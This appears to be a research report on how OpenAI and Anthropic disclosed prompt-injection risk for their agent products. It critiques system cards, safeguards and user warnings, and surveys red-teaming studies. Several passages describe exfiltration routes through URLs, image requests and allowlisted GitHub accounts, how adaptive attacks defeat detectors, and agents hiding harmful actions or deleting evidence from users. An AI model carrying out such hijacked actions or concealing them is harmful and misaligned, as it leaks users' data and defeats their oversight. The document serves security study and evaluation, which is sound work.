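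The 99.5% score is the most quotable of the four but the least informative about the risk. OpenAI generated these test pages synthetically. Synthetic attacks are easy to produce in bulk (the smallest set that could yield 99.5% has 182 attempts), but they tend to resemble one another and to reflect attacks the developer had already thought of. OpenAI had also trained the model to resist prompt injection. If the training examples came from a similar generator, the test would mostly measure how well the model had learned that generator's style. The test also mixed attempted theft with instructions that were only irrelevant, so the theft rate on these pages is unknown.

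A test on which a model scores almost 100% also can't show whether the next model is better. OpenAI makes this point in the same card about its standard test for disallowed content, which its recent models pass almost perfectly. It planned to stop publishing those results and use a harder set. The visual-browser scenarios are the nearest equivalent to a harder set for prompt injection. The failure rate for unwanted instructions was ten times higher on them, although the change of browser may account for part of that.

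### The missing figure for the whole product

OpenAI stated above the results that its tests cover only the model's behaviour, not the "full end-to-end stack" of defences. A 33% failure rate therefore doesn't mean that a third of such attacks would have succeeded against a real user, because some would have met a monitor, a confirmation request or a blocked connection. OpenAI did not publish the residual risk, which is how many attacks would still have got through.

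OpenAI published the recall of Operator's monitor, its rate of false alarms and a judgement of the remaining failures, but published none of these for ChatGPT agent. If the new monitors caught 99% of the attacks that the model obeyed, as Operator's did after its update, the 33% would fall to about 0.3%. If they caught only 79%, as Operator's did the day before the update, it would fall to about 7%, roughly twenty times as high. Nothing in the card helps a reader choose between these estimates. Both assume that a monitor is just as good at catching attacks that fool the model as it is at catching other attacks, and both ignore confirmations and Watch Mode.

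The card covers biological weapons much more completely than prompt injection, for which it reports results only for the model alone. As a precaution, OpenAI decided to treat ChatGPT agent, which ran on a new model, as capable of helping a novice create a biological threat. The model alone responded safely to 87.9% of challenging prompts written by specialists. OpenAI explained that other safeguards had to handle the rest, and it published their performance too. A classifier that picks out biology-related conversations had a recall of 96% and a precision of 74%. A second model, which judges whether the content is dangerous, had a recall of 84% on difficult examples and a precision of 65%.

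Because of this gap, ChatGPT agent's 33% cannot be compared with the 11.2% for Claude for Chrome, and the two figures do not show that Anthropic's product is three times safer. Anthropic measured its rate with its new safeguards on, used different attacks, and did not report theft separately.

### The safeguards around the model

OpenAI listed five safeguards against prompt injection besides the model's training, and noted that it had left others out. Each of the five weakens at least one part of the lethal trifecta.

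| Safeguard | Part of the trifecta it weakens | Measurement in the card |
|---|---|---|
| Monitors and filters | Untrusted content | None |
| User confirmations | The way to send data out | 91% overall, 99.9% to 100% for critical actions |
| Watch Mode | Access to private data on logged-in sites, and the way out from them | None |
| Memory switched off | Private data | None |
| Limits on the terminal's network access | The way to send data out | None |

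The monitors and filters scan for attacks in what the agent reads, and OpenAI could update them quickly as it learned of new ones. These updates help once an attack is known but give little protection to the first people who encounter it.

Confirmations are the only safeguard on the list with published results. OpenAI trained the agent to ask before actions that affect the outside world, such as sending an email or completing a purchase. OpenAI found that it did so 91.0% of the time, compared with 92.1% for Operator on o3. OpenAI said the agent's figure was an underestimate because many of the apparent failures were errors in the evaluation. For critical actions, the agent asked in every test involving financial transactions or changes to document permissions, and in 99.9% of those involving high-stakes messages. OpenAI had earlier published a rate of 94% for Operator on o3, so it had evidently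 changed the evaluation.

OpenAI reported these rates as evidence about honest mistakes, such as buying the wrong product, and then cited them in its account of prompt injection. The card does not indicate that the tests included an attacker. An attacker can target the confirmation step itself, as the "mailbox hygiene" email in Anthropic's post did, so the 100% rate for financial transactions may not hold under attack. Confirmations could also miss less obvious kinds of theft. Opening a web address containing stolen text looks like ordinary browsing, and OpenAI did not say whether the agent would ask first.

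OpenAI said in the launch post that it had trained the agent to refuse high-risk tasks such as bank transfers. This could limit the damage from some attacks, because a model that refuses these tasks for its user should also be less likely to carry them out for an attacker. But in OpenAI's tests, the agent refused only 89% of such financial tasks, compared with 98% for Operator on o3. The user would have to catch many of the rest at the confirmation step.

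OpenAI turned Watch Mode on when the agent used the visual browser in a sensitive context, such as a logged-in email or bank account, and kept it on for the rest of the task. The agent then paused whenever the user became inactive or left the conversation. The agent kept its access to private data and its ways to send data out, and Watch Mode limited these only if the user noticed an attack and stopped it. Watch Mode also seems to have covered only part of the product, since OpenAI described it for the visual browser and not for connectors. In the restaurant example, an agent that read the reset code through a Gmail connector might never have triggered it.

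Willison tried Watch Mode in ChatGPT Atlas, OpenAI's later browser, on GitHub and an online banking site. It did not seem to trigger on either, and Atlas kept navigating after he switched to another application. He thought the idea sounded reasonable but wanted to see it working before he counted it as a meaningful protection. Atlas was a separate product and may have had different triggers, so his test doesn't show that Watch Mode failed in ChatGPT agent. But the card gives no figure for how reliably Watch Mode turned on, so readers have little evidence beyond informal trials like this one.

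Disabling memory was a stronger safeguard. ChatGPT's memory stores facts about the user from earlier conversations, and an attacker cannot use the agent to steal facts it cannot read. The agent could still access the user's emails, files and logged-in accounts, which are usually more valuable.

The agent ran code in a terminal that could make only GET requests, the kind a browser uses to fetch a page or an image. A GET request can still carry stolen text in its address. OpenAI set a stronger limit by allowing the terminal to fetch only images and certain datasets, such as commonly used official government data, along with associated information. A list of approved dataset sites would keep out an attacker's server. But OpenAI did not say whether images could come from any site. If they could, a request for an image might still have carried data to an attacker.

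In the launch post, OpenAI described two more limits. Connectors could read from accounts but not act in them, so an attacker could not use a Gmail connector to send mail. Users typed their passwords in a "takeover mode" in which ChatGPT did not collect what they entered, although the agent could still act in the account once they had logged in.

The strongest safeguards, the memory and terminal restrictions, would have held even if the model had followed an attacker's instructions. But the theft tests with failure rates of 22% and 33% used the visual browser. The protections there were monitors with no published recall, confirmations that OpenAI had apparently not tested under attack, and supervision expected from the user. OpenAI advised users to disable connectors when a task didn't need them, which was probably the most useful advice in the launch post because it puts private data out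 of the agent's reach.

### Withheld attacks and unnamed testers

Several cybersecurity organisations tried to attack ChatGPT agent before its release, while OpenAI ran its own tests. OpenAI published neither the attacks nor the specific changes it made in response, to avoid "providing a roadmap for future attackers". This is a fair reason for withholding working attacks, because anyone can paste a successful injection into a web page without understanding why it works, and the product was about to reach many subscribers. The reason is weaker for attacks that OpenAI had already blocked. OpenAI had shown the survey email in Operator's card, and Anthropic later described its mailbox attack in detail, both after new defences had stopped the attacks.

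OpenAI gave no reason for leaving out the names of the testing organisations, and the names would not have helped an attacker. OpenAI had named 48 individual testers and two companies in Operator's card. The security firms may have asked for anonymity in July, or their contracts may have required it.

The biology tests in the same card show that OpenAI could have disclosed who did the testing, roughly how hard they tried and how often they succeeded, without explaining how to repeat the attacks. OpenAI reported that 16 testers with relevant PhDs made 179 submissions, 16 of which exceeded its internal risk thresholds. It also named FAR.AI, a research organisation that found three partial vulnerabilities in 40 hours of testing, and the UK AI Security Institute, which found seven universal attacks. OpenAI reported that it had patched all seven.

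The ChatGPT agent system card identifies its prompt-injection testers only as "several organizations". A security team can't tell from this whether the testing took specialists weeks or just a few afternoons, whether the testers adapted their attacks to the monitors, or how many attacks still worked on launch day. An outside researcher can't repeat the tests or ask the testers what they thought of the result.

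AI Lab Watch's *ChatGPT Agent*, a review published the week after the launch, examined the evidence on dangerous capabilities and the related safeguards but did not discuss prompt injection. The reviewer noted that testers had found weaknesses in the biology safeguards and OpenAI had fixed them, so it was unclear how hard it would be to find new ones. This criticism also applies to prompt injection, where readers know even less because OpenAI did not publish how many weaknesses the testers found.

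### What became of the launch restrictions

OpenAI described Watch Mode, the terminal limits and the memory restriction as measures "at launch" that it might revisit. In the launch post, it said it expected to keep adjusting how much oversight it required from users. The agent's release notes, OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent* (2025), have only two entries, for the launch and for the extension to Enterprise and Edu plans on 8 August 2025. Neither records a change to the restrictions, but OpenAI may have changed them without adding an entry, so a reader can't tell how long each one lasted.

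OpenAI has since withdrawn the product. The help page now opens with a notice that ChatGPT agent is no longer available and directs users to ChatGPT Work. Further down, it still lists the plans on which agent mode is "currently available", describes Watch Mode in the present tense and refers readers to the July 2025 card for more on the safeguards. Some subscribers seem to have had no warning. In *Agent mode menu disappeared after recent performance issues (Plus plan)*, a post on OpenAI's forum, Bradleycooper asked why a feature of a paid plan had vanished without notice. The first reply said that the feature's availability was under investigation.

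OpenAI released ChatGPT Work on 9 July 2026, according to its *ChatGPT release notes*. The product's cloud browser was at first more restricted than ChatGPT agent had ever been. An early version of the help page *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* told users to keep to supported public websites that did not require them to sign in or pay. This kept logged-in accounts out of the browser, although the assistant could still reach private data through connected apps.

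OpenAI removed that limit on 25 August 2026. Plus and Pro subscribers could have ChatGPT Work complete tasks on some websites that required a login, and OpenAI invited them to "step away while it keeps working". Watch Mode had paused ChatGPT agent in the same situation. According to OpenAI's current help page, *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*, a task can continue after the user closes their computer, and sessions stay logged in for later tasks until they expire. The page does not mention Watch Mode.

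The limits on the terminal have loosened too. In *Understanding ChatGPT Work*, Willison (2026) found that the cloud version of ChatGPT Work had a code environment with internet access and a full Chrome browser that runs without a visible window. Memory has returned in at least one OpenAI agent. In September 2026, the company introduced always-on agents called "dots", and its release notes describe a memory that a dot uses both in the app and in text messages with its user.

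OpenAI replaced some of the supervision with other controls. It says that, by default, the cloud browser asks for permission before visiting a new website, and that a separate model checks each sign-in request for phishing. ChatGPT still asks for confirmation before payments, bookings and other consequential actions. OpenAI's launch post, *ChatGPT is now a partner for your most ambitious work* (2026), adds that a model reviews important actions in connected tools before they happen, and that administrators can restrict network access. These controls may well work better than relying on an inattentive user to watch an inbox, but neither the launch post nor the help page gives an attack rate that would show whether they do. On the help page, OpenAI says only that it tests for prompt injection and that its safeguards don't eliminate every risk. An administrator who had approved ChatGPT agent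 because of Watch Mode would have had to work out from help pages and release notes that its successor could keep working unsupervised in a logged-in account.

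## Written warnings that gave no attack rates

On 9 September 2025, two weeks after publishing attack rates for Claude for Chrome, Anthropic released a feature that lets Claude create spreadsheets, slide decks, documents and PDFs. Anthropic published no attack rates for this feature, but it warned users that their data might be at risk and explained on a help page how an attacker could steal it. It did much the same for Claude Cowork in January 2026. In February, OpenAI introduced a standard warning label for features that connect to the network.

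### A file tool that runs code

Claude produces the files by writing programs and running them in a sandbox. In its launch post, Anthropic mentioned this "private computer environment" only briefly and focused on the spreadsheets and slides. Willison found on launch day that the environment was a Linux container with 9 GB of memory, in which Claude had administrator rights and could run Python and Node.js programs.

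Willison then tested the network connection. Requests to several outside sites came back as forbidden, but Claude could install a package from PyPI, the public repository of Python software. A proxy server seemed to check each request against an allowlist, and he later found the full list on Anthropic's help page. It contained two Anthropic addresses, GitHub, and the sites that distribute Python and JavaScript packages.

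A list of approved sites keeps Claude from contacting a server that the attacker owns, but the attacker can still use an account on an approved site such as GitHub, where anyone can open one. Willison guessed that this was why Anthropic still warned of leaks after restricting the network so tightly. Because Anthropic had published the list, he could spot a likely weakness within hours of the launch, which he couldn't have done from an attack rate. Outsiders later demonstrated data theft through both file creation and Cowork, and Willison noted that the Cowork attack used an Anthropic address on the approved list.

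The brief warning at the end of the launch post also told users to monitor their chats closely. Users had to turn the feature on themselves, under a heading marked "Experimental", and could first read a similar warning beside the switch.

Anthropic was much more specific on the help page. Besides the theft of connected data through the sandbox, it warned that hidden instructions could trick Claude into running untrusted code. It listed the data at risk as the user's prompts, project contents, Google accounts, and anything Claude reaches through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting assistants to other services.

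On the current version of the page, Anthropic adds that Claude can leak only the data available to it in that conversation. Someone who uploads one spreadsheet and has no connectors switched on risks the spreadsheet and whatever they typed. An administrator can use this rule to work out what data each group of staff might lose. The Chrome post gave an attack success rate but no such account of the possible damage.

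### Safeguards without results

Anthropic also listed its safeguards, which *Anthropic Claude's New File Feature Raises Security Red Flags* (Constantinescu, 2025) reported two days after the launch. Users could switch the feature off, watch Claude work and review its actions afterwards. Anthropic limited how long sandbox sessions could last and how much network and storage they could use, and a detector stopped the work if it found a prompt injection. The current page adds that users never share a sandbox, and that people on individual plans cannot publicly share conversations containing files Claude made.

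Most of these measures would do little against the data theft described on the same page. Separate sandboxes protect users from one another, but the theft can happen within one user's sandbox. Time and storage limits hardly matter because a single request can carry a password or a contract. A later review may reveal the loss but cannot undo it. Only the allowlist, the injection detector and the user's attention could prevent a theft.

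Anthropic published nothing about how well the detector worked, such as its recall or how often it stopped legitimate work. OpenAI had published both figures for Operator's monitor in January 2025.

Anthropic stated that it had "performed red-teaming and security testing" on the feature and that testing was continuing. It did not say who the testers were, how many attacks they tried, how many worked or what it had fixed. The statement is some evidence that Anthropic took the problem seriously, but it would be equally true whether the attacks had never worked or had worked half the time.

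Anthropic now encourages organisations to evaluate the protections against their own security requirements. They can evaluate the allowlist by reading it. To evaluate the detector, they would have to write attacks and run enough of them to estimate a rate, which few customers are equipped to do. Anthropic had presumably done some of this testing already.

Suppose a company wants Claude to turn suppliers' invoices, which are untrusted content, into a spreadsheet while a Google Drive connector is on. The company can learn from the help page that a malicious invoice might cause a leak from the Drive, and that switching off the network closes the route through the sandbox. But if it needs the network, it can't tell whether such an invoice would succeed one time in ten or one time in ten thousand, and those rates would probably lead to different decisions.

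The written description of the danger from file creation has stayed accurate longer than the Chrome rates, which applied to a model and a version of the extension that Anthropic soon replaced. More than a year later, Anthropic still uses nearly the same words, and they are still correct because the route from private data to the network doesn't depend on the model. The description is enough for an administrator who only has to decide whether to allow network access.

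### How an experiment became the default

Anthropic made file creation generally available on paid plans on 21 October 2025, along with new controls over the network. It is now on by default for everyone, including people on the free plan, although the network settings differ:

| Plan | File creation | Network access from the sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Free, Pro, Max and Ultra | On by default | On, for approved sites |
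| Team | On by default | Off by default in one passage, on for package managers in another |
| Enterprise | On by default for new organisations | Off by default |

The entry for Team plans reflects a contradiction on the help page. The availability section lists network access as off by default, but the set-up instructions list it as on, with access to package managers. A copy of the page that Anthropic published in May 2026 and a copy from late November both contain this contradiction, so Anthropic left it uncorrected for about six months.

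This slip matters more than it would on most help pages because it concerns the setting that controls whether the sandbox can send anything out, and because the page is Anthropic's main account of the risk. The owner of a Team account cannot rely on the text and has to check the setting.

Administrators can turn the network off, limit it to package managers, add particular sites, or open it to almost the whole internet, which Anthropic calls the riskiest choice. Anthropic advises cautious organisations to start with the network off, and claims on the same page that turning it off "eliminates this risk entirely". It mentions the route through connectors only further down, where a hurried administrator could miss it.

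For individual users, the change of default weakened the warning. In September 2025 they saw it when they turned on an experimental feature. Someone whose feature is already on has no particular reason to open the settings or the help page. A person on the free plan who asks for a household budget may not know that Claude is running code, let alone that the code can reach the internet. Anthropic still advises users to monitor Claude and stop it if it uses data unexpectedly.

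### Cowork and "suspicious actions"

Anthropic released Cowork on 12 January 2026. The user gives Claude access to a folder and sets it a task, such as turning screenshots into a list of expenses. Claude then plans and carries out the work with less supervision than in a chat. *Anthropic launches Claude Cowork, a file-managing AI agent* (Nolan, 2026) described the product as designed for people without technical skills.

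In its launch post for Cowork, Anthropic warned that Claude could take destructive actions, such as deleting files, if instructed to, and might misinterpret what the user wanted. On prompt injection, it said it had built "sophisticated defenses" but that agent safety was "still an active area of development in the industry". It said the risks were not new, though Cowork might be the first tool this advanced that some people had used.

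This is an honest statement that nobody has solved the problem, which is unusual in a product announcement, but it describes the risk less fully than the file creation warning. Anthropic did not explain in the post what data an attacker could take or how it would leave, give an attack rate, or describe the defences. It left the details to a help page.

Willison quoted the advice on that page, which told users to keep sensitive files such as financial documents away from Claude, limit the Chrome extension to trusted sites, and be careful about extending Claude's internet access. It also told them to monitor Claude "for suspicious actions that may indicate prompt injection". Anyone can follow most of this advice once, before starting a task, but monitoring requires continuous attention and some idea of what an attack looks like.

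Anthropic called Cowork a research preview, but every paid plan had access within eleven days. The product opened to Max subscribers first, to Pro subscribers four days later, and to Team and Enterprise customers by 23 January. Anthropic had not added an attack rate to its announcement by then.

The current help page, Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork safely*, is a considerable improvement. Anthropic explains that an injection can succeed only if Claude can both read content from sources the user doesn't trust and take actions that could harm the user. Removing either condition makes an attack harder. Users can apply this rule to new tasks without knowing anything about language models, for example by not letting Claude send mail while it is reading web pages.

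The page also shows that monitoring has become difficult. It still includes the line about suspicious actions, but Anthropic now tells users they "shouldn't expect to validate every individual command". It advises them to look for broader signs, such as Claude opening files they never mentioned or doing more than they asked. Scheduled tasks run on Anthropic's servers while the user is away, and Anthropic acknowledges that nobody can monitor them in real time. It suggests keeping these tasks away from sensitive data and checking the results afterwards.

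Anthropic comes closest to giving a rate when it says that the chances of an attack are "still non-zero", which could mean one in three or one in a million. As with the Chrome extension, it holds users responsible for whatever Claude does, which here includes scheduled tasks that run unattended.

### OpenAI's labels and Lockdown Mode

On 13 February 2026, OpenAI introduced an in-product "Elevated Risk" label for some existing features of ChatGPT, the Atlas browser and Codex, its coding agent. The label is an icon of an exclamation mark in a shield, usually with a link to more information. OpenAI gave the example of the Codex setting that allows internet access. On the settings screen, OpenAI explains what the access changes, what risks it may introduce and when it is appropriate. Developers can also restrict Codex there to particular sites and types of request.

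According to OpenAI's help page *Elevated Risk labels*, the label marks features with risks that the industry's safeguards don't yet fully address, most commonly prompt injection. OpenAI mentions a short list of labelled features, but neither the announcement nor the help page includes it, so a security team would have to go through the products to compile its own.

The help page also contains a legal condition that is missing from the announcement. OpenAI offers labelled features on an "optional and early access basis", outside the standard representations and warranties for its generally available services, so the label is partly a notice that OpenAI promises less about them. OpenAI tells users to turn these features on only if they understand and accept the additional risks.

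OpenAI has not published a threshold for removing a label. It said in the announcement that it "will" remove one when it determines that security advances have "sufficiently mitigated" the risk for general use, but it says on the help page that it "may" do so once the risks are "reasonably mitigated". Neither wording refers to an attack rate, an outside test or a period without incidents. Unless OpenAI published at least one test result when it removed a label, users could not tell whether the feature had become safer or OpenAI had become more tolerant of the risk.

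OpenAI announced Lockdown Mode on the same day. The setting blocks or limits specific capabilities, so its protection doesn't depend on the model recognising an attack. OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode* lists the main restrictions:

- ChatGPT can browse only stored copies of web pages, so a request cannot carry data to a live site.
- It may not show images in ordinary answers and cannot fetch them from the web.
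- Deep research, which produces long reports from many web sources, and agent mode are off.
- Users cannot let code written in Canvas, ChatGPT's editing workspace, use the network.
- ChatGPT cannot download files for analysis, though users can still upload their own.

Lockdown Mode does not change memory, file uploads or conversation sharing. It also does not change network access in Codex, even though that is OpenAI's own example of a feature with an Elevated Risk label. A developer who sees the label has to change the Codex setting, because turning on Lockdown Mode does not protect against that risk.

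OpenAI first offered Lockdown Mode only to organisations, through ChatGPT Enterprise, Edu, and the versions for healthcare and teachers. On 4 June 2026 it began extending the mode to personal accounts and to small businesses that manage their own subscriptions. For these users, the mode also blocks live access to connected services, and actions in them, when either conflicts with its protections. In larger organisations, administrators decide which connected apps remain available. OpenAI advises them not to allow any action whose results an attacker might be able to see, even in an app they trust.

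An attack rate matters less for this kind of protection than for most, because a user can read the list and see that the obvious ways for data to leave have been removed, and an outside researcher can test each restriction separately. OpenAI lists remaining risks, including connected apps, unforeseen combinations of features and new techniques. Users can also turn the mode off for a single chat from the box where they type. Hidden instructions can still influence ChatGPT's answers, so an attacker could conceivably try to persuade the user to turn it off.

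Users have to decide whether Lockdown Mode is worth the loss of so many features. OpenAI said in February that most users don't need it, and that it was for a small set of people such as executives and security teams at prominent organisations. That may be right, since these people are more attractive targets. But OpenAI gave no estimate of how often attacks succeed with the mode off, so a lawyer or doctor with confidential files has only this general advice to guide the decision.

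### Whether users can watch for an attack

Anthropic asks users in its warnings for both file creation and Cowork to watch Claude and stop it if something looks wrong. When a researcher reported a working data-theft attack on file creation, Anthropic at first pointed to the same advice, according to TechRadar's *Claude can be tricked into sending your private company data to hackers*.

Willison had objected to the advice on launch day, writing that it smelled to him like "unfairly outsourcing the problem to Anthropic's users", though he was not sure what more Anthropic could do. In his comments on Cowork, he objected on behalf of non-programmers but credited Anthropic with being honest that it could not guarantee to stop every future attack.

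The concession is fair about prevention, because no developer has a complete defence, but it is too generous about the rest. Anthropic could have published the detector's results, or kept the sandbox's network off whenever a user had a connector on. Either would have made less depend on the user.

Monitoring works only if users are looking at the screen when the attack happens, see the relevant action, realise that it is not part of the task and stop it before it finishes. A network request can take a fraction of a second, so even an attentive user may notice only after the data has gone. There is now a fair amount of evidence on whether users see such actions and recognise that they are not part of the task, and most of it is discouraging.

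The most direct evidence comes from *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026), in which 303 people worked with agents that an attacker had compromised. Each participant did three tasks, such as choosing a job candidate or answering email, and every task contained an attack. In five of the nine scenarios, the attacker hid instructions in something the agent read. The researchers did not tell participants the study was about security. Afterwards, the researchers asked them whether anything in the agent's output had seemed unusual or questionable, and counted both "yes" and "unsure" as noticing.

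Participants saw one of three warnings. The percentages in the paper fit a count of tasks, with three for each participant:

| Warning | Tasks in which the participant noticed something | Count implied by the percentages |
|---|---|---|
| A notice shown once at the start | 8.6% | 47 of 549 |
| A reminder with every response | 20.0% | 36 of 180 |
| An alert that interrupted the work | 25.0% | 45 of 180 |

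The paper's abstract gives 8.6% as a share of participants, which makes the result look slightly worse than it was. Apparently 85 of the 303 people, or 28%, noticed something in at least one of their tasks, but only 2.7% correctly identified an attack, according to the paper.

The notice shown once is the closest equivalent to a line at the end of a launch post, and only 24% of the people shown it noticed it. The interrupting alert did better, but it appeared when the agent produced suspicious output, so a real product would need a detector good enough to trigger it. The alert's benefit also depended on how easily people could check the agent's work. In a web-search task, the share of people who noticed a problem rose from 9.8% with the notice to 50% with the alert. In the email task, which most resembles the theft Anthropic describes for file creation, the agent leaked personal information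 and deleted the evidence, and the share rose only from 9.3% to 15%.

Li and colleagues also argue that technical experts do worse than other people. Under the static notice, experts noticed something in 6.8% of tasks and other participants in 9.6%, but that gap is small enough to be chance. It is safer to conclude that expertise didn't visibly help. Willison's objection was about non-programmers, but this evidence suggests programmers may not be much better at noticing problems.

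According to the study's description of its method, the three groups had about 100 people each, but the results tables list 183, 60 and 60. The participants also handled invented data, and might have watched an agent more closely in their own mailbox. The comparison between warnings is less reliable than the general finding that people miss most attacks.

Reminders and alerts also often led people who saw them but missed the attack to trust the agent more. One said that the alert "improved my overall sense of safety". OpenAI's labels and Anthropic's notices could have the same effect on some users, who may take a warning as a sign that someone is handling the problem.

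Approval prompts should be easier for users than open-ended monitoring, because the work stops until they answer. Developers have good data on these prompts, mostly from Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers. Anthropic reported in *How we built Claude Code auto mode* that users accepted 93% of permission prompts, and in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that the figure had risen to 97%. By contrast, users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval.

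Most commands are harmless and deserve approval, so a 97% approval rate doesn't prove that people have stopped reading the prompts. To test this, Anthropic had an outside firm hire 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and replace one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused 13.6% of these commands overall, about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts. An automated classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

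Anthropic had a reason to publish an unflattering result about human review, because it was announcing that the classifier would replace most prompts. The testers also knew that the environment was artificial and that they had little to lose, so developers protecting their own computers may be more careful. But the gap between the testers and the classifier is very large. The testers caught only six commands that the classifier missed, so using both would have raised the share caught from 89.0% to 89.6%.

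Human review did better, though still poorly, in an independent study, *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026). In the condition where they did best, participants approved 40% of prompts for actions that went beyond what the agent should have done. They approved 67% in a condition where they had written their own permission rules, but that figure includes only actions the rules had referred back to them, so it doesn't show that writing rules makes people careless. Both figures are far too high for approval to serve as the main defence.

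One problem is that approval prompts often leave out information the user needs. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had set the agent to approve everything automatically. In 31 the prompt was uninformative, typically because it showed a command without its effect on the user's files. A request to run a program called "setup.py" looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code is inside to run. Data theft through Claude's sandbox could look equally routine, like another program run while making a spreadsheet.

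Many people respond to permission prompts by turning them off. Anthropic found that 62% of Claude Code users had at some point bypassed permissions or chosen "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions began with permissions bypassed. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, cautions that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than a real preference, so these choices are weak evidence of consent.

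Better displays of an agent's actions have helped users less than one might hope. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested ways of presenting an agent's action record so that users could find its mistakes. According to *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026), users found the basic record cumbersome, and an interface designed for finding errors raised their confidence more than their accuracy. Anthropic counts "user-friendly summaries" of Claude's actions among the safeguards for file creation. These summaries may well make the work easier to follow, but the study suggests that users could feel better protected without catching many more attacks.

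*Looks Fine to Me* (2026) began with a study of 12 people's everyday use of AI and found that they were often unaware of their own lapses in oversight. This is a problem for a warning that depends on users' attention, because someone who believes they are already monitoring Claude has no reason to change what they do.

The most reliable advice is what users can follow before a task begins, such as leaving a connector off, sharing only one folder or disabling the network, because it works even if they don't watch the task run. Anthropic's and OpenAI's warnings contain a good deal of this advice, which would be even more useful if the safest settings were the defaults.

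On 22 October 2026, Anthropic announced that an automated check would replace user approval of each action as the default in most Claude apps on Pro, Max and Team plans. It still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. A month after the announcement, Anthropic still told users on its help page for file creation to monitor Claude and stop it if they saw it using data unexpectedly.

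## What independent experiments show about attack success rates

If Anthropic and OpenAI had put an attack success rate beside each of these warnings, the rate alone would not have told users much. Outside researchers have attacked the same model in different ways and got success rates that differed several-fold. Their experiments show what a reader needs to know about a test before relying on a figure such as Anthropic's 11.2% for Claude for Chrome.

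### Old attacks and new ones

On 17 January 2025, six days before OpenAI released Operator, the US government's AI Safety Institute, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), published an early demonstration of agent hijacking in *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*. The institute tested an agent running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was among the models most resistant to hijacking at the time. It used AgentDojo, a free set of simulated workplaces in which an agent comes across a planted instruction while doing an ordinary task, such as handling email.

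The strongest attack already in AgentDojo succeeded 11% of the time against an agent running Claude 3.5 Sonnet. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then wrote new attacks for that model. They developed the attacks on some tasks and measured them on others, so the result doesn't merely reflect attacks tailored to the test cases. The best new attack succeeded 81% of the time against the same agent. Anthropic has since retired Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but later researchers have found similar gaps.

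In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked twelve published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. The developers of most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero, but the researchers' attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. In one of their methods, a language model proposes an attack, sees how the target responds and revises the attack, for up to 800 tries per scenario. OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini, with no added defence, resisted AgentDojo's standard fixed attack every time, but this iterative method succeeded in 75% of scenarios.

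Some of these attackers had help that a criminal would probably lack. Against detectors, the search had access to the detector's confidence score after each try. Against MELON, a defence that runs the model a second time to check for suspicious actions, the search succeeded 76% of the time without information about how the defence worked and 95% of the time with a full description.

By 2026, fixed attacks had become even less informative. Saban's *Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents* (2026) tested handwritten attacks, based on descriptions in earlier papers, against agents operating simulated websites. None of 140 attempts on multi-step tasks worked against Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.4, so the 95% upper confidence limit on the success rate for attacks of this kind is 2.6%.

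Saban also ran a simple adaptive attacker, which added random strings to the attacks and kept any that worked. It failed in all 100 attempts, but it had only five tries at each target. In the search against GPT-5 Mini, half of the successful attacks took about 58 tries or more, so a limit of five would have missed them. Saban does not conclude that the newer agents are safe from stronger attackers.

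The same two models did much worse as coding agents. Saban's attacks used "skill files", documents that an agent loads to learn how to do a task. The most successful method worked in 40 of 40 attempts on Sonnet 4.6 and 79 of 100 on GPT-5.4. This is a harder test than a hostile web page, because an agent is supposed to follow a skill file. Still, someone deciding whether to use Claude Cowork, which works with files, could learn very little from a 0% attack success rate measured in a browser.

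The newest experiment, *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026), used teams of AI agents that shared notes while they looked for attacks. The researchers work at Google DeepMind and attacked Google's own Gemini models as well as three open-weight models from other companies. Weaker Gemini models failed against Gemini 4 Argon in all 100 scenarios of the main comparison. When Argon attacked a copy of itself, it succeeded in 13 scenarios within 150 tries and in 34 within the full 320.

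"Adaptive" can therefore describe an attacker that never succeeds or one that succeeds in a third of scenarios. The success rate depends on the attack method as well as the model. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) adapted two older jailbreaking methods to AgentDojo. According to Kurakin and colleagues, it found that methods that optimise the attack text mathematically work less well on larger and newer models. A developer could use one of these methods, accurately call the test adaptive, and report a low success rate.

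Developers no longer put much weight on the standard fixed tests. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes the commonly used robustness tests as saturated, with almost no room left for the company's latest models to improve.

### Repeated attempts

A model's answers vary, so an attack that fails once may work later. When CAISI made 25 attempts at each of five harmful tasks, the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%. If each attempt had an independent 57% chance of success, at least one of the 25 would have been practically certain to succeed on every task. At least one of the five tasks must have stayed fairly hard, which is further evidence that the simple formula overestimates the effect of repetition.

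In a public competition in March and April 2025, almost 2,000 participants made about 1.8 million attempts to attack 22 models on a platform owned by Gray Swan, an AI security company. They succeeded against every model, according to *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025). Attacks hidden in outside content, the kind that threatens users of browsers and connectors, succeeded 27.1% of the time, compared with 5.7% for attacks typed directly to the assistant, as in a jailbreak.

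The organisers then selected and replayed 4,700 successful attacks. With one attack per scenario, models broke their rules in 20% to 60% of scenarios, and with ten attacks most models came close to 100%. The rates are high partly because every attack in the set had already worked against some model. They are a reasonable guide to what a criminal with a collection of proven attacks could do, but would overestimate the success of someone starting from scratch.

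### One model with four attack rates

Gray Swan's next large competition dealt only with indirect injection. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, report that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. In most scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the agent carried out the harmful action and then hid it from the user in its final reply. Claude Opus 4.5, which newer models have since replaced, did best. Its results can be expressed in at least four ways:

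| What the rate counts | Claude Opus 4.5 |
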